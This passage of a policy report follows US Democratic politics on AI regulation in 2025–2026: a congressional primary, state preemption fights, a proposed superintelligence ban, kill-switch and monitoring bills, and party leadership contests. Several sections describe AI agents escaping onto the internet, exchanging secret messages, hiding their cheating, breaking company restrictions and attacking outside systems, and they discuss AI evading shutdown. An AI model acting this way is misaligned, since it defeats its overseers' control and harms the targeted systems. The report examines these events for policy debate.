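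The final law's narrower definition of an incident comes from SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The original text, like SB 1047, would probably have required a report of such an attack.

### The campaign against Bores

Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. In November 2025 he learned that a super PAC called Leading the Future had made him its main target, and it later promised to spend at least $10 million, as Bores (2026) recounted in The Nation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future had more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

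The group objected to Bores's AI law, but an early advertisement attacked him over immigration. Bores had worked for Palantir, which has a contract with ICE. The advertisement said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE," according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract, and his lawyers demanded that the group stop. He also pointed out that the group took money from Lonsdale. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, replied that Lonsdale had given to the group's Republican affiliate, not to the one running the advertisement.

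Vlasto told reporters that Bores wanted to please "his ideologically motivated doomer supporters," but his group spent $326,000 on a message about ICE instead of putting that line on television. This suggests the group thought deportation would hurt Bores more among Manhattan Democrats than a belief in AI catastrophe would, though it doesn't show that voters agreed with him about AI. Bores's own reply was about "our safety, our workforce, and our kids' minds," which was not an extinction warning either.

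*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups favoring AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million to support him, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. On 23 June he lost the primary to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and favored a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so voters who wanted AI regulation could choose either man. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler and Hochul, and that a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. The result is therefore not good evidence that Democrats had rejected the warnings or that the industry had bought the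 seat.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That is possible, but $19 million of friendly spending may also have helped, and one result isn't enough to separate the two effects. Testing whether concern about AI catastrophe swayed voters would require candidates who disagreed about it and a survey asking voters whether that disagreement decided their choice. This was also a single race in one of the country's wealthiest districts.

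According to Gizmodo (2026), Bores wrote that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. He had an interest in presenting himself as the exception. In his concession speech, he said he had not entered the race "to make a point about AI."

### What Democrats said in defense of state laws

Leading the Future and the Trump administration both wanted one national framework in place of state laws like his. Democrats fought preemption several times in 2025 and 2026, but they seldom made the risk of catastrophe their main argument.

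In June 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI rules in their budget bill, Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed an amendment to remove it. The ACLU (2025) and the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to senators in support of the amendment. The ACLU warned about discrimination in housing, credit, education and employment, and the AFL-CIO warned about "unsafe and unethical" uses of AI against working people.

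Republicans tried again that November to pass preemption through the annual defense bill. Markey and Elizabeth Warren told fellow Democrats that it would endanger "our children, our workers, our grid, and our planet," as quoted in MLex's *US Senators Markey, Warren say colleagues should oppose NDAA* (2025). The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which represents the party's left wing in the House, cited inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes, and teenagers who had killed themselves after chatbots validated their impulses. These harms were already occurring, most had identifiable victims, and parents could understand them without having an opinion about superintelligence.

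Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws. In March 2026, Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to cancel it. Two of the bill's House sponsors, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, had publicly taken the risk of extinction seriously. Their announcement, Capitol Releases' *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation to Repeal White House AI Moratorium*, referred to "commonsense safeguards" against rapidly evolving technology. Chris Murphy of Connecticut, a Senate sponsor, accused Trump of protecting "the profits of his billionaire buddies," according to his office.

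Catastrophic risk became more important to the argument in June 2026, partly among supporters of overriding state laws. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create federal rules for the most capable models and, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed overriding state laws.

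State laws on frontier models, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were the most exposed to this draft, because it might not have affected rules on how people use AI after its release. Yet state lawmakers who opposed the draft in a letter to Congress, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), described their duty to protect "children, workers, artists and creators, families, and consumers." Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) named three of those groups in its headline.

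Extinction is an awkward argument for state laws. A runaway AI would not stop at a state border, so someone who fears one might well prefer a single strong national law. In the summer of 2026, though, the only American laws requiring developers to plan for such a catastrophe were state laws. Rep. Ted Lieu praised Trahan and Obernolte for their draft but objected to overriding the states for three years, and said any preemption would need "a very strong federal standard," according to his office.

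## The bill to ban superintelligence and its critics on the left, September 2026

Sanders's data-center bill would have limited how much capacity AI companies could add, but not what they built with the computing power they already had. By August 2026 he wanted limits on the AI itself. In a letter to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, he told them to "stand by your words" and pause development, and he wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026).

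Axios then asked possible 2028 presidential candidates about a pause, and none embraced it, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, said a pause was fine, "but then what?" Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

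Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, when they had published only a summary. Common Dreams reported that they had introduced it that day, but their announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming." They released the full text on 23 September. The bill still had no number that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

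### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently bar any person or organization from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced AI." Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that this term covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order and California's SB 53. A computing cluster just large enough to fall under Biden's reporting rule could in theory perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. Outside researchers have estimated that OpenAI used roughly twice that many to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023, so the pause would cover new models trained with no more computation than GPT-4 if they met the bill's threshold.

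The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would advise the department.

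A federal official would therefore judge whether a model was safe enough, much as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had proposed in 2023. Under SB 1047, the developer would have made that judgment.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compared to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company and permanently stops it from doing business.

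The bill would also make it U.S. policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and tools such as export controls. This would require the president's cooperation, because Congress can't negotiate treaties. The day before the bill appeared, Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

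The end of the pause would also depend on the president. A president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the department with people from the industry and have them write weak rules, while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving posts empty for years. Under the data-center bill, by contrast, construction could resume only after Congress passed new laws.

### Who supported it

Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar were the only sponsors named in the main reports of the bill's unveiling. More lawmakers had joined Casar in milder steps that did not commit them to a ban. In August he led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses, and he later said that executives had not answered most of his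 questions. According to Casar's office, Delia Ramirez of Illinois and 17 other House Democrats, including Ro Khanna, Rashida Tlaib and Jasmine Crockett, joined his call for hearings with AI chief executives.

Some of the bill's supporters worked for the companies it would restrain. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names two. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games." Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most probably end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity."

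Some people who feared superintelligence did not endorse the ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach." The bill also had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Progressives hoped it would at least influence the next presidential race, and Sanders said that "candidates have got to start talking about it now," as Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*.

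### Would the ban cover a model already on sale?

OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If Astra also counted as superintelligence under the bill, OpenAI would have to withdraw it, and the new department would supervise its destruction. That would depend on which of the sponsors' definitions became law.

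The 3 September summary covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That day's announcement refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence." By 23 September the sponsors had moved toward this narrower description. Stan describes the bill's text as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti also uses the word "exceeds."

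The difference between matching and exceeding people matters because an AI system can qualify as AGI just by matching them, so the summary would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence. If Brockman was right about Astra, the model would have been illegal under that wording on the day it went on sale.

The answer also depends on which humans a regulator uses for comparison. By late 2026 commercial models could already do a broad range of tasks better than an average adult, including translating, writing software and answering examination questions in law and medicine. Beating the leading expert in each field is much harder, particularly in work that takes weeks and involves many decisions. How a regulator counts tasks also matters. An examination question and a year-long research project could each count as one task, and a model would do much better on a list made up mostly of examination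 questions.

| Wording | Does it cover Astra, compared with an average adult? | Compared with leading experts? |
|---|---|---|
| "Match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks (summary, 3 September) | Yes | Possibly, since equaling them in many fields would be enough |
| "Surpass human intelligence" (announcement, 3 September) | Probably | Probably not |
| Beat humans in most domains or tasks (bill, 23 September) | Probably | Probably not, unless short tasks dominate the count |

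The sponsors almost certainly did not mean to outlaw every leading chatbot. Charters for advanced AI would have little purpose if the ban already covered nearly all of it, and Casar said he was excited about "medical breakthroughs." American courts also tend to read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. But an engineer who might go to prison for 20 years should not have to rely on a judge to work out which humans Congress meant.

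A narrow reading could exclude an AI system that was worse than people at most work but still very dangerous because it was excellent at hacking and hiding. The bill partly addresses this with a second definition, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In the September summary, that included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government." "Undermining" could cover a great deal, including a well-run disinformation campaign. Nobody could safely test whether a model was able to disempower humanity, so officials would have to infer it from smaller tests.

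Casar pointed to a more practical provision on "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include an AI system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Researchers can test for all of these, which makes them a better basis for a law than a comparison with human intelligence.

Reports differ on what would follow from a positive test. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. If Roll Call is right, the deception test alone could outlaw models already on sale, since chatbots sometimes deceive their users. The sponsors' September documents are also inconsistent about systems that can resist shutdown. In the announcement, the ban would cover systems capable of "subverting shutdown commands," but in the summary, that ability is among the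 faults the department would have companies remove.

### The July escape as evidence

The sponsors' main evidence that companies were losing control was the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. By their account, over 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack itself, which is compatible with the sponsors' figure if the others used the message board without joining the attack.

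The announcement quotes three of the messages, including "We should obey collective" and "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." They are chilling but weak evidence of what the agents were trying to do. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a lot of fiction about robots, and these are only three messages out of tens of thousands. It is more telling that, according to Axios, the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions. They had evidently understood the rule and worked around it, as people worried about loss of control had predicted.

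OpenAI did lose control for a time, because it could not stop something it did not know about. But the agents were looking for answers to a test people had given them. To end human control permanently, an AI system would have to keep going after people had found it and were trying to shut it down. The July incident makes the early steps of such a takeover more believable but does not show that a model could complete the later ones.

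Sanders and Casar also said that two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, had acknowledged cases of their AI "escaping human control" and hacking into outside systems. "Escaping" is too strong a word for the Anthropic cases. The company explained in September that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still faulted the models for discounting evidence that the outside systems were real, so the incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of a plan to escape.

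The announcement also says that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, and warns of bioweapons that could kill tens of millions. That is a reason to restrict what models can do, but it concerns people misusing AI rather than losing control of it.

Finally, the sponsors cited promises made by AI companies. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if a system went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar said that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That is hard to prove because each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate, which is also a good argument for having someone else decide. Casar complained that AI was "less regulated than the average food truck," and he had a point about advance approval. A food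 truck usually has to pass an inspection before it opens, while an AI developer needs nobody's approval to train a model, even in California.

### Why the sponsors blamed "AI oligarchs"

The announcement begins by saying that the bill would stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control." Sanders used similar language about the data-center bill in March, saying in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that a "handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the country's future. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of that bill, gives Elon Musk's fortune as $826.6 billion just before quoting his remark about "summoning the demon."

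Many progressives had distrusted the extinction warning because it came from the people selling the technology. Sanders treated the same statements as admissions. A progressive could then believe Altman about the danger and support a ban without accepting his advice on safety rules or trusting him to manage the danger.

The frame also fitted Casar's existing message. Earlier in the year, he had urged Democrats to become "AI populists" on the side of workers who thought AI would "make a few billionaires into trillionaires," according to *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026). The bill let him make a much more serious accusation against the same opponents.

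But if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one built by a public university or a workers' cooperative would be just as dangerous as one built by Musk. Accordingly, the bill's ban applies to everyone. Sanders's wish to spread the industry's wealth is also in tension with the ban. In June he had proposed a public investment fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund held that stock, the public would gain from the companies' growth and could lose money from the pause he was now demanding.

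### The case against in the American Prospect

*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) was a strong attack from the left on the wider alarm about AI among Democrats in Congress. Wimbish and Dayen wrote it after the ban was announced but before its full text appeared. It ran on 15 September in the American Prospect, a liberal magazine that had also criticized the industry, accusing Anthropic six days earlier of building a system to monitor activists.

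They argued first that panic leads to bad policy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade," and in their view his statement had set off "mass panic," the worst conditions for making good law. The Patriot Act gives this argument some support, since Congress passed it, with its broad surveillance powers, only six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

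But Sanders had already asked for a pause in August, so Coxon's warning can't explain why he wanted one. Wimbish and Dayen's own list of events that deepened the "frenzy" includes a report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. That is a reason for concern however calmly people discuss it. The warning about haste applies better to how the bill was drafted. The sponsors announced a ban before they had published a text, and within three weeks they had changed the definition that prison terms would depend on.

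The second argument is in the article's subtitle, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" Sanders and Casar had partly conceded this when they said the escaped agents were "violating the law." If an agent damages a company's computers, the company can sue the developer for negligence. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a developer that deceives customers about safety, and antitrust officials can act if rivals collude. None of this requires a new act of Congress, which is an important advantage when a bill has almost no chance of passing.

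The argument holds up well for ordinary hacking and fraud. It is much weaker for extinction, because lawsuits and fines mostly come after the harm, and none of these laws requires a company to show that a model is safe before training it. Hacking laws also usually require that a person intended to break in, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended that.

Wimbish and Dayen also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had financial reasons for their new caution. Both companies were spending their investors' money very quickly, and a slowdown would let them spend less. Altman had just said he would not take OpenAI public that year "given everything happening with safety," and Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Amodei also said that "the government and the public need to have a stake" in AI, which Wimbish and Dayen interpreted as a request for taxpayers' money.

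The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. A company short of cash would normally want to sell shares to the public, so delaying the sale would be an odd response. The delay would make more sense if OpenAI wanted to avoid showing its accounts to new investors. A company can also benefit from a slowdown that is necessary, and the companies' finances do not explain warnings from people outside them, such as Coxon.

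The last objection concerned competition. Amodei wanted the largest AI companies to be allowed to coordinate a slowdown, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appeared to be setting up a body to write their own standards. Wimbish and Dayen called this "cartelization." Rivals who agree to hold back their products ordinarily risk breaking antitrust law, and consumers have good reason to object.

### How much of the criticism applies to the bill

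Sanders and Casar shared the worry about self-regulation. On 23 September Sanders compared the industry to a car speeding towards a cliff and said the driver should "hit the brakes", not merely slow down. He added that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" must not write their own rules. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments, based on a company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry." Under their bill the government would set the same limit for everyone, so companies would not need a private agreement. On this point the bill answers the Prospect better than Amodei's essay does. It also goes well beyond the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill announced on the same day as the ban that would have produced only voluntary guidelines.

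The bill could still protect the leading companies from competition. During the pause, OpenAI could presumably keep selling Astra if the model did not count as superintelligence, while a smaller rival could not train a model to compete with it. OpenAI would also save the cost of training its next model. Afterwards, every developer would need a charter, which companies with large legal departments would find easiest to get. Deborah Raji made a similar complaint about licensing in 2023. The department could reduce the problem by giving new companies simpler applications or help with safety tests, but the official summary contains no commitment to either.

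The bill would also hurt the companies, because investors value them largely for what they might build next, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would rule out the most ambitious thing they could build. A pause with no fixed end could hurt a company that needs new money every year. The bill's overall effect on OpenAI's finances is therefore hard to predict and would probably depend on how long the pause lasted.

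Other critics on the left denied that superintelligence was close enough to need a law. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Embracing AI for the Dumbest Possible Reason*, written before the bill, argued that companies were building "an aura of inevitability" around artificial general intelligence, and asked why an industry supposedly so essential was so bad at making money. From that point of view, banning superintelligence promotes the companies by treating their boldest promise as fact.

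If these critics are right that superintelligence is a fantasy, the permanent ban would do almost no harm, because nobody could build what it prohibits. The pause would still do substantial harm, because it would stop new models trained with 10²⁵ operations, however far they were from superintelligence, and some of those would be useful. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that had sent a sceptic to Schumer's doomsday forum, makes the same objection. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" and said more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

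Sanders and Casar could answer that even a modest chance of losing control makes a pause worth some lost products. They could argue this without showing that superintelligence is near, but they would still need to say when the pause has achieved its purpose. They tied its end to the department's staffing and rules, neither of which shows that anyone has learned to control the next model.

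## Party leaders and presidential contenders after the researchers' warnings, September to December 2026

The extinction warning reached a much larger audience five days after Sanders and Casar announced their ban on superintelligence. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had worked at the company for only four months and gave up his equity to speak out. His post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

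Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the probability of extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years." Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's post, expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment.

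Coxon's best-known sentence is about what AI researchers believe. His colleagues' posts are good evidence that some of them believe it, but do not establish whether they are right. Axios suggested why a 10% risk sounded so alarming outside the laboratories, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving those odds of catastrophe for its next aircraft. The comparison explains the public's reaction better than it supports the number, because engineers can estimate crash rates from millions of past flights, while Hubinger's figure is a judgment about a machine that nobody has built.

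Some people took Hubinger's post for marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he had given up his stake. The same week, as Wimbish and Dayen noted, Anthropic said it had halted "several efforts by scientists" whose research could have led to biological weapons. Members of Congress were therefore hearing about both routes to catastrophe at once.

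### What Democrats proposed in September

By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," said Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland congressman. They agreed much less about what to do. Sanders and Casar wanted to stop companies from building the most dangerous systems. Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, wanted to make sure people could turn them off.

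Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had written their AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Giella (2026) explains in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain a way to suspend or shut them down. If a system was causing harm, the homeland security secretary, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence could step in. The bill treats loss of control as a serious risk but does not limit what a company may build.

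Lieu's switch, like the shutdown duty in SB 1047, would have been useless in July until OpenAI discovered what its agents had done. It also might not stop copies that a model had made of itself on other people's computers.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thought lawmakers should require monitoring instead. He said AI systems had not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down," and that the debate showed how "nontechnical" some people were. In the July attack, the agents did break into another company's systems, but people could still stop them. Monitoring would probably have helped more than a switch that month, but the two measures work best together, since a company that detects a rogue model still needs a way to stop it.

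In September, the Senate blocked a similar switch bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Moran, Lieu's co-sponsor, responded to the alarm by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and calling for prudent policymaking. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

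Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. A select committee is a panel that Congress creates for a particular subject, usually for a limited time. Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Solender's sources said Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to create it if Democrats won the House. Some members disliked the idea because it might take work away from their own committees, but most of the sources thought it had wide support. On 29 September Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a Senate version (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

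Many other Democrats talked about taking up AI in 2027. Joe Morelle of New York said it "should be one of our top priorities in the next Congress." Greg Landsman of Ohio said that, compared with reducing the national debt, regulating AI was "so straightforward." House Democrats already had a panel, which included Lieu, preparing AI policies in case they won a majority. Those policies were less straightforward than Landsman suggested. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had described a party split in June between seeking compromise and writing sweeping rules.

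Democrats had little choice but to wait. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the House was due to meet for only four more days before the election. Its speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow data-center bill and nothing broader. But waiting also let Democrats avoid choosing between Lieu's bill and Sanders's while blaming Republicans for inaction.

The bluntest Democratic dissent came from a committee's ranking member, its senior Democrat, who spoke to Solender anonymously. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said of Coxon, adding that people who make "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility.

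This rule of thumb is based on how alarming a claim is, so it would count against a true warning as much as a false one. It is understandable, because people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times, but it also gives experts a reason to tell Congress less than they believe. Coxon had written that AI "could" kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will.

The same lawmaker supported a select committee for a very different reason from Gallego's, saying it would be "a waste" for the lawmaker's staff to study AI in depth when another panel could do it. Support for the committee is therefore poor evidence that a Democrat accepted the extinction warning.

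### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and the party will then gain the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Jeffries will become speaker of the House. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026).

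More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress (quoted in Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country." Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies.

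It is much harder to show that the extinction warning mattered. The exit poll combined AI with data centers, so someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of human extinction could give the same answer. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that people had called this the "AI election" and that 81% of voters in his group's poll wanted candidates who supported AI safety. But hardly anyone opposes safety, and "AI safety" can cover anything from chatbots for children to a rogue superintelligence. Axios had pointed out in September that worries about work, electricity prices and data centers were turning Americans against AI well before most of them heard about extinction.

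Schumer seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Two days after the election, he said his priorities would include protecting consumers from higher energy costs linked to data centers, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Technology shares fell sharply that day, partly because investors feared the new Congress would slow AI development.

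Investors may have overestimated what Democrats could do. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules on AI, and before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators if all of them vote. Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators, even if none of their own defected. They could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass each year, which are harder to veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate," and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

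### Schumer and Van Hollen

AI then became part of the contest to lead Senate Democrats. On 12 November Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, backed by progressive groups, challenged Schumer for majority leader. A week later John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan" for AI. He called the next two years an "audition" in which Democrats had to deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

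Hickenlooper began with families' energy bills, farmers' water and young people losing entry-level jobs. He then wrote that experts saw a growing risk of a catastrophic incident in the short term. He suggested that the Senate consider a select committee and a ban on recursive self-improvement to keep AI from advancing beyond people's ability to control it.

Van Hollen responded with his own plan. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he wanted mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a bipartisan joint congressional committee. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on science. His plan would prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade shutdown switches and other human controls.

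The last proposal would restrict how companies develop AI as well as how people use it. It is narrower than the Sanders and Casar ban and could be easier to defend, because it targets one step in the usual account of how people lose control of AI. But it could be hard to define. The most advanced models were already writing their own internal code by December, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). A company that uses a model to fix a bug in its successor's training software is already using AI to improve AI. A workable ban would have to distinguish this from AI development that runs without people, and officials would need access to the laboratories to tell which was happening.

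Schumer answered through a spokesperson, who said that Senate Democrats would make AI "a top priority" and that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an agenda for January. The spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation that would address risks to "our national security, workers and consumers" and keep America ahead in innovation. The statement did not mention rogue AI, though national security could cover it. In 2023, Schumer had asked seventeen guests for their p(doom) and spoken of reducing existential risk.

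Schumer won the leadership vote on 1 December by 38 to 12, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The vote was not a referendum on AI. Van Hollen had argued mainly for a new face after Schumer's decade as leader, and the two men agreed on most issues, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The ballot was secret, and some senators were bargaining for committee seats or leadership jobs. When the two men appeared together afterwards, ABC quoted both on the economy.

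Hickok and Rotenberg thought Schumer had made a "consequential mistake" in 2023 by holding his AI forums behind closed doors, and they wanted the Senate to work on AI in public under the next leader. That would make it easier to see which senators accept the extinction warning.

The leadership team that Schumer announced on 3 December includes people who disagree about how far to go on AI. Sanders will chair outreach, with Luján as his deputy. Mark Warner, who called the data-center moratorium "idiocy" in March, will be vice chair of the caucus. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who had already criticized the idea of waiting until January, will be whip, the second-ranking leader.

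### The second alarm, in late November

On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

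Coxon had warned mainly about systems that companies would build in the next few years. The new report was partly about models that they already had but had not released, which made it harder for Democrats to treat the danger as a matter for later. Four senators responded:

- Mark Kelly of Arizona asked why the country was waiting when it had "built protections for nuclear weapons." He wanted safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now."
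- Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to say "we will take this up next year" when the risks were imminent.
- Van Hollen said that "inaction is not an option" and that Congress must step up.
- Sanders said the people creating AI feared it could soon escape their control, and told Congress to "pause advanced AI development NOW."

Mills also quotes Van Hollen as saying that "the flashing red lights couldn't be brighter," but the link on those words leads to a post by Schatz, the same one Mills cites for Schatz's own remark. Either the name or the link is wrong. The phrase is probably Van Hollen's, since it is easy to paste the same link twice when compiling quotations, but this can't be confirmed from the article.

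Only Sanders asked for a halt. Kelly's demand was closer to something the companies had already accepted in principle. Sam Altman had said in September that having independent evaluators with "employee-like access" was a great idea and that OpenAI would do it. A law would make such access compulsory and could stop a company from ending it when an evaluator found something embarrassing.

Schatz's complaint is awkward for his own party. Republicans still ran the Senate and deserve most of the blame for the delay. But Morelle had spoken in September of acting in the next Congress, and Schumer's office had just promised to "hit the ground running" in January. Democrats could not pass a bill on their own in November, but if they had united behind one, companies would have known what to expect and the party would have saved time in the new year.

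### The agenda in early December

The Associated Press reported on 4 December that Democrats aimed to prevent AI's worst harms. The report opens with models that have "gone rogue" and carried out cyberattacks, and with the concern that AI might one day evade human control altogether.

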